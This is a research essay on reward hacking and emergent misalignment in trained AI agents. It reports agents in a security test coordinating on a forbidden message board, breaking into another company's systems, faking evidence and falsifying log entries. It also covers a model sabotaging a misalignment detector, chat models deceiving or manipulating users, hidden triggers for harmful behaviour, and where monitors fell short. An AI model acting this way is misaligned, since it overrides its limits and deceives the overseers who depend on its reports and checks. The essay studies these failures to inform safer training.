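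Broken tasks probably made the problem worse. Suppose GRPO is training a model on eight attempts at a task with no legitimate solution. Seven fail and score 0, while the eighth takes a forbidden route and scores 1. The successful attempt gets an advantage of about +2.65, compared with +1 for each success on a task that half the attempts solve. The other seven each get about −0.38, including any that correctly reported that the task was impossible. Other methods that compare attempts at the same task would have a similar effect. OpenAI says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved in the intended way.

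Impossible tasks also mattered in the July test, where OpenAI's models had never correctly answered 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was roughly 47 times as likely as any other to come up there. The same model, with the same training, mostly stayed off the board when it had a task it could do. Part of the difference may be that an agent that solves its task can submit its answer and stop, while an agent with an impossible task keeps working and has longer to find the board.

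The attempts reached another company because containment was lacking. The package service had security flaws that nobody knew about, and OpenAI's monitoring of many of its other systems did not cover these tests. Better containment could have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but it would not have made them less inclined to look for forbidden routes.

The contest that ended on GitHub had a similar mix of causes. Its two sets of instructions conflicted, which is a fault in the test, and its restrictions had a gap. But earlier models received the same instructions and gave up on the submission when they met the restrictions, so the new model's persistence was also a cause. OpenAI wanted persistence because it lets a model solve hard problems.

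### Narrow roles, limited permissions and human decisions

A defender of agents can reply that none of these cases tested a well-designed system. Drexler, for example, proposes giving each system a defined role with limited authority and leaving decisions to people. The ExploitGym agents had narrow roles on paper, with one task each and no permission to communicate, but the shared package service let them ignore those limits.

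Some evidence suggests that such measures work. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers use. The tendency to compromise computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold. The model's behaviour therefore still depended on its setting after training, which supports nostalgebraist's view that context matters a great deal. However, even a low rate can be dangerous when many agents run at once. If 10% of 20,000 agents would otherwise compromise a system, a hundredfold reduction still leaves 20, and a single agent started the main message board in July.

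OpenAI also ran its automatic reviewer, a second model that examines risky actions before they happen, on records of the attack. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. A separate monitor that reads agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack. These results are encouraging, but they may overstate how well the monitoring would catch a new kind of misbehaviour, because OpenAI had improved it with hindsight. The independent investigators did not assess any of these safeguards.

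OpenAI withdrew access to its long-running model, trained it to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause the session until the user decides what to do. OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier failures and says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, though it gives no rates. It also says it saw no serious evasion in the first several weeks after restoring access.

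OpenAI rated every action that the safeguards missed as low severity. In one, the model issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop on that machine. The command did no harm because it timed out. Judging severity by what happened, rather than by what the command would normally do, makes a monitor look better than it is.

Human decision points help only if people act on the information they have. On 27 June, staff had the relevant facts and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule is easier to follow when false alarms are rare. Someone who has to judge dozens of alerts a day is much like the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments, who had too little time to check what they were approving.

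Agents also need a person they can ask. METR found that some agents saw no easy way to report what was happening, and others thought reporting wasn't their job. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" and set a deadline. OpenAI is now building training tasks that teach models to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources.

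### Scoring the route as well as the result

OpenAI is also expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task and reward it for stopping when a task is broken. Suppose an agent earns 1 for completing a broken task by a forbidden route, and s for honestly reporting that the task is broken. If the grader catches the forbidden route with probability p and cancels its reward, that route earns 1 − p on average. Honest reporting therefore earns more only when p is greater than 1 − s. If an honest report earns nothing, the grader has to catch every case just to make the two rewards equal, but if it earns 0.5, catching slightly more than half is enough to favor honesty.

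The July agents show why credit for stopping matters. They expected a check on their method, and many tried to fake the evidence for it. They had little to gain from stopping, because an honest failure would score 0. Scoring the method also requires a record that the agent cannot alter, and the two reports are hard to reconcile on this point. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 of its transcripts, all of which looked like small tests, while OpenAI says no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see.

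Credit for stopping can also teach an agent to give up too easily. If declaring any task broken earns 0.5, an agent earns more by stopping than by attempting a task it would solve 30% of the time. OpenAI avoids this by rewarding only correct reports of broken tasks, but this requires knowing which tasks are broken. According to METR, ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible by the intended method. Even 30% would be about 269 tasks, but OpenAI's models had failed to find the correct flag for only 198. If both figures are right, the models had found correct flags for some 70 impossible tasks, presumably by unintended routes, and a grader that checked only the flag would have counted those as successes.

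### A comparison that would isolate open-endedness

The incidents combine vague or conflicting goals, powerful tools, long episodes and incomplete checks, so they cannot show how much each factor contributes. Researchers could separate these factors by giving copies of one model the same few hundred bugs to fix in an isolated simulation of a company's computer systems, including simulated colleagues, suppliers and websites.

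| Feature | Bounded version | Open version |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Names the fault and forbids other changes | "Sort out the tax problem" |
| Actions | Edit the files that contain the fault | Run any command, send email, use the simulated internet |
| End | 50 steps | 5,000 steps |
| Check | The tests, plus a comparison of everything else in the system before and after | The tests alone |

They would train one copy on the bounded version, one on the open version, and four more on tasks that are bounded except for a single feature. They would then test all six copies and the original model in the same open setting. Some of the test tasks would be impossible. Readers who did not know which copy they were judging would mark every unrequested action.

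If the copy whose only open feature was the check takes more unrequested actions than the fully bounded copy, training with the incomplete check caused the difference. If all the copies act alike, the differences in training had little effect. The researchers could then take one copy and bound each feature in turn during testing, to see which features give an agent the opportunity to misbehave. Training on all sixteen combinations would take more training runs but show whether features reinforce one another, as powerful tools and an incomplete check probably do.

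The readers should count unrequested actions per step as well as per episode. Suppose an agent takes at least one unrequested action in 2% of its 50-step episodes and in about 86% of its 5,000-step episodes. Its rate per step could be the same in both, because longer episodes give it more chances to take one. A higher rate per step in the long episodes would mean that the agent's behaviour gets worse as it works.

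## Whether a rewarded habit becomes something the model pursues

The agents that attacked Hugging Face spent days trying to satisfy a strict grader that did not exist, and they changed their methods as they went. ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins looks more like a verbal tic. Reward may have strengthened both behaviors, but they need different remedies, because a developer can suppress a tic by telling the model to avoid it, while a system that pursues a goal may find another way to reach it.

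### Habits, dispositions and aims

Suppose a judge model scores answers higher when they contain historical asides, and a model trained on those scores learns to write them. The model may have learned a triggered habit of writing asides only when a prompt resembles those in its training. It may have learned a general disposition to ramble, which appears even in tasks where no judge rewarded it. Or it may have acquired an aim, meaning a result that it plans towards and tries new methods to reach when the old ones fail. The aim could be the asides themselves or a high score from the judge.

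| Change in circumstances | Triggered habit | General disposition | Aim of pleasing the grader | Aim of writing asides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prompt looks nothing like training | Asides stop | Asides continue | Asides continue if the model expects a grader that likes them | Asides continue |
| The model learns that graders now dislike asides | Asides continue | Asides continue | Asides stop | Asides continue, perhaps only when nobody is grading |
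| A filter deletes every aside | The model writes them anyway | The model writes them anyway | The model looks for other ways to please | The model disguises them or puts them elsewhere |

The last column describes the kind of preference that Yudkowsky and Soares expect models to develop without anyone choosing it, while Turner doubts that ordinary training makes models aim to please the grader. One row of the table is rarely enough to decide which column fits a model. For example, a model that wants approval may drop its asides when it thinks nobody is grading, which looks just like a triggered habit. The mentions of goblins were more than a triggered habit because they spread beyond the personality that earned the reward, but OpenAI described nothing that resembled planning.

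The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats these outcomes as possible stages of one process, in which a model exploits a weakness in one task, then learns a more general way of pursuing whatever evaluators reward, and in some cases begins to take the evaluator itself into account. The experiments below show parts of this progression in different models and by different methods.

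### Habits that depend on the user

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, on ratings from users simulated by other language models. After each update, the training program collected new conversations and ratings.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned to do |
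|---|---|---|
| Talk about personal problems | Support for a harmful desire | Encourage drug use, violence or theft |
| Booking tickets and tables | No mention that the booking system had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user took the risk and enjoyed it | Leave out the dangers |
| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse the user's view, however extreme |

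In these runs, all the users rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then repeated the first setting with only 2% of users rewarding it, and gave the model notes on each user's character. The model learned to encourage harm when talking to the 2% and to behave properly with everyone else. In one pair of test conversations, a chef admitted to shouting at his staff and his wife. The model praised him for recognising the harm when the notes described him as independent, but told him that his staff and family were weak when the notes described him as gullible.

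Standard tests did not detect this. On two measures of flattery and one of toxic language, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.14, 0.31 and 0.12, and the model that had learned to target the 2% scored 0.13, 0.30 and 0.10. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training lowered the scores to 0.06, 0.24 and 0.04, but did not reduce the harmful behaviour in conversations about personal problems.

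As another remedy, Williams and colleagues had a judge model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this seemed to make the trained model switch from lying about failed bookings to nudging users away from booking at all. The training program could have produced this switch, even though it looks as if the model found a new way to pursue an aim. The program sampled many replies and reinforced those that still earned good ratings, so the model never had to compare the two tactics itself. To show that it was pursuing an aim, the model would have to change tactics in this way within one conversation, after training had ended.

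When the researchers let the model reason in a private scratchpad, some of its reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but more often the model justified whatever training had rewarded. Still, the behaviour often carried over from one setting to another, beyond its original triggers. All the users were simulated, and the main experiments optimised only one or two turns of conversation, which gave the model little opportunity to plan.

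### Misconduct that no grader rewarded

In November 2025, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a study of models that learned to cheat in real training environments. The blogger thezvi describes it in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*. The researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat, either through invented documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding tasks that Anthropic used for its own products. Some of these tasks rewarded solutions that passed the check without doing the work, and the model learned to produce them.

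When the model learned to cheat during training, it also began to misbehave in ways that earned no reward. It cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about malicious goals and pretended to share its developers' values. When the researchers asked it to work on the study's own code, it tried to sabotage the study by writing a deliberately weak tool for detecting its own misalignment.

The researchers next applied RLHF with ordinary chat prompts. The model then behaved well in chat-like tests but continued to misbehave in agent tasks, including the sabotage test. Removing examples of cheating from the training data did not help, but closing the loopholes and using more varied safety training did. When cheating worked only half the time, the effect was roughly half as large.

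The sabotage is good evidence that the model learned something broader than the rewarded trick, because no grader rewarded sabotage. It is less clear whether the sabotage is evidence of an aim. A weakened detection tool would help a model that aimed to avoid correction, but a model imitating a fictional rogue AI would also write one. The most informative result came from an experiment that left the cheating in place.

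### Changing the training prompt

In that experiment, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider misconduct disappeared. They tested five versions of the instruction. This technique, called inoculation prompting, changes how the prompt presents the rewarded behaviour without changing the grader.

In one experiment in *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate programs that all passed the visible test by writing in the expected result. They added to each training prompt an instruction asking for such a program, then removed it for testing. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model did better than it had before training, even though every training example was a cheat. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much less well, so the benefit did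 not come simply from using different prompts in training and testing.

A likely explanation is that imitation training changes a model most when the answers it trains on are improbable for that model. If the prompt already makes a cheating answer probable, training on that answer has less effect on how the model behaves without the prompt. In four of five cases, instructions that produced more of the unwanted behaviour before training also tended to prevent more of it afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The wording also matters, since telling a model to "behave as if" a user's solution was correct reduced flattery far more than telling it to "respond as if" it was.

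The technique may also turn a general disposition into a habit that appears when triggered. A separate work with the same title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found it relatively easy to bring back the suppressed behaviour with a prompt such as "You are evil". Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that innocent cues can also trigger bad behaviour. They trained models on harmful examples, such as recipes with poisonous ingredients or code with hidden security flaws, and applied various remedies. They then asked the models unrelated questions, with and without a cue that resembled the training data.

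| Training | Cue | Harmful answers without the cue | With the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes and 80% safe recipes | Boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip | 0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% helpful chat | A request to format the answer like code | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 helpful chats | The same request | Near 0% | 0.41% |
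| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users requested for teaching | A mention of preparing class materials | Near 0% | 7.1% |

In another experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 90 examples whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. The model then gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same format as the 90 examples. Training with an inoculation prompt about adopting unexpected characters cut this to 1% or less in seven of ten runs. But repeating that prompt at test time raised the rate to nearly 100%, and even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters often triggered the Hitler persona.

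These models learned by imitation, so the results may not fully apply to reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues came closer to reinforcement learning by training GPT-4.1 on its own wrong answers. Harmful answers then appeared only when the researchers repeated the exact inoculation prompt, at a rate of 11.6%, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

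Teaching a model in advance that cheating is compatible with good values seems less effective than saying so in the prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried this with about 56,000 invented documents, then used GRPO to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. It found that the documents did not prevent the wider misconduct. The study ran each condition four or five times and used a version of the environment without loopholes as a control.

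Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected to inoculation in an exchange that thezvi reproduces. He argued that developers can tell a model that cheating is fine on a practice problem, but not on a crucial task. A member of OpenAI's testing team replied that other checks could catch cheating on crucial tasks, and that the model would at least be less likely to be malicious. That reply works only for tasks whose results someone can verify.

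### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A direct test for the aim of pleasing a grader is to change what the model thinks the grader wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, did this at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader internally and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Their method has four steps:

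1. Write thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader prefers one behaviour and another party, such as users, prefers the opposite.
2. Write a matching set with the two preferences swapped.
3. Train one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe what the parties prefer but never show a model acting on it, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate.
4. Give both copies the same tasks and compare how often they show the behaviour.

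Setting the grader against another party matters because a model that learns only that graders like single quotation marks in code may assume that users like them too. The researchers measured the difference as

gap = logit(rate when the grader favours the behaviour) − logit(rate when the other party favours it),

where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. To check the method, they trained three models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of four kinds of task.

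They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew as training continued, whichever party the grader opposed. The gaps between the other parties changed much less. The rise in the grader's favour was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but the results were mixed on the other two.

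In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish the job only with that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with gaps calculated from the percentages.

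| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Changing the grader's supposed preference roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking the promise, but multiplied the late version's odds by about 68. The pattern was similar in a second task, where the model could falsify reports to regulators.

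Learning to cheat had the same kind of effect. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks where they learned to alter the tests. Højmark and colleagues then used documents to teach the cheating and original versions of each model about graders' preferences in coding style. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points, compared with 2. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so a habit of altering tests does not explain the larger shifts by itself.

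A fixed habit would not change with the grader's supposed preferences, and quotation marks don't help a program work, so the results are the best evidence here that reinforcement learning can make a model respond to its grader as such. But the tasks were short, and the model only had to choose between options it was given. A learned rule of doing what graders prefer would be enough to produce these results, without any planning. The researchers' definition covers both a model that pursues approval for its own sake and one that pursues it as a means to something else.

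The rising trend comes from a single training run. Later versions might also have absorbed the documents better, though Højmark and colleagues examined this and other explanations and found that none accounted for the change. They needed many attempts to get the method working, so if a new model shows no effect, the documents may simply have failed.

Researchers could study tangents with the same method. One copy of a model would learn that graders like historical asides and users dislike them, and another would learn the reverse. If both copies kept writing asides at the usual rate, the asides would look like a habit or disposition. If only the first copy did, they would look like a way of pleasing the grader.

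### Explanations that need no new aim

Models trained to write insecure code have gone on to praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice. Nobody rewarded them for this, and it serves no obvious purpose, so the idea that they are pursuing a goal explains it poorly. A better explanation may be that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and training on bad conduct makes it more likely to answer as a villain.

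Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found patterns in models' internal activity that correspond to such characters. One of them, a "toxic persona", controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. A few hundred harmless training examples were enough to restore good behaviour, which would be surprising if the model had acquired a deep aim. But the results of Dubiński and colleagues suggest that a model that seems to have recovered may still misbehave when given the right cue. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that a shift towards darker characters is only part of the explanation, and that the model's handling of characters may also break down.

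Stories about villains may supply a harmful character, but a model seems to adopt it mainly when the training data puts that character in the assistant's role. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) strengthened single internal patterns in well-behaved models, which made them give harmful answers up to 62% of the time. They traced these patterns to web pages about villains and domination. Training on those pages did not reliably cause misbehaviour, but training on the same content rewritten as requests and answers did.

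This explanation fits the Anthropic study well. The cheating earned the same reward with or without permission, but the wider misconduct depended on how the prompt described the cheating. If reward alone had created an aim, permission should have made little difference. The explanation fits the o3 results less well, since a model playing a villain has no particular reason to use the quotation marks that the grader rewards. A model playing a character who always tries to please the grader would have a reason, but that is close to what the researchers mean by reward-seeking. Playing a part also doesn't make a model safe, because a model playing a saboteur can still damage real code.

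Prompts can also suggest the behavior being studied. The model in the Anthropic study received information about cheating before it had a chance to discover any, so the study is better evidence of what happens after a model learns to cheat than of how often models would start cheating unaided. *School of Reward Hacks*, a 2025 collection of training examples, raises a related difficulty. According to *RH-Detect* (2026), it consists of short language and coding tasks whose prompts state a scoring method that a model can exploit. If a prompt announces that an essay will earn points for certain keywords, a model that stuffs the essay with them may be cheating or may be doing what it thinks the user asked. Comparing these examples with the same answers under prompts that openly request keyword-stuffing would help to distinguish the two.

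Models may also recognise that they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that sided with users because it thought graders would reward that choice. This is one reason the researchers changed models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt.

### What proofs give a model to pursue

If a prover can only submit text to Lean, training can't reinforce plans to send an email or obtain more computing power, because the prover can't carry them out. The prover might still develop a goal within the task, such as getting proofs accepted, but it would pursue that goal by writing more proofs that Lean accepts. This supports Drexler's view of provers as bounded services.

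Two things could weaken that conclusion. Provers usually start as language models, which have been trained on text about graders, cheating and rogue AI. The checking software may also have gaps, like the one that let DeepSeek-Prover's empty proofs through, though an exact check would have none. If a model learns to exploit such a gap and recognises this as cheating, the Anthropic study suggests that the effects could extend beyond mathematics once somebody gives the model tools.

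None of the experiments in this section trained a model on formal proofs alone. The closest is *Countdown-Code* (2026), which uses arithmetic puzzles. RH-Detect describes a task of this kind, in which a model can earn its reward either by solving the puzzle or by altering the program that checks the solution. The puzzle is nearly as bounded as a proof, except that the model can alter the checker. Models that learned to cheat also cheated on other programming problems, though less often on harder ones. Because the cheating spread only from one coding task to another, it is little evidence about whether anything learned from proofs would spread to email.

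Adding agent tasks lets the model do things other than write proofs, and it may learn that some of those actions are rewarded. Honest proof training might dilute the effect, as happened in the Anthropic study when cheating worked only half the time. But the fish recipes suggest that dilution can also hide a problem. A model trained on 80% proofs and 20% flawed agent tasks might write sound proofs, behave well in conversation and misbehave only when a prompt mentions files and commands.

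To find out, researchers could train separate copies of one model on proofs with an exact check, proofs with a leaky check, flawed agent tasks, and a mixture of exactly checked proofs and flawed agent tasks. Another copy would get as many flawed agent tasks as the mixture contains but no proofs, to show what the proofs contribute. All the copies would then take the test of beliefs about graders, followed by long agent tasks in which every familiar trick fails and only an unfamiliar one works. A copy that kept trying its old trick would be acting out of habit, while one that worked out the new trick, and stopped using it after learning that the grader no longer rewarded the result, would be planning for the grader's approval.
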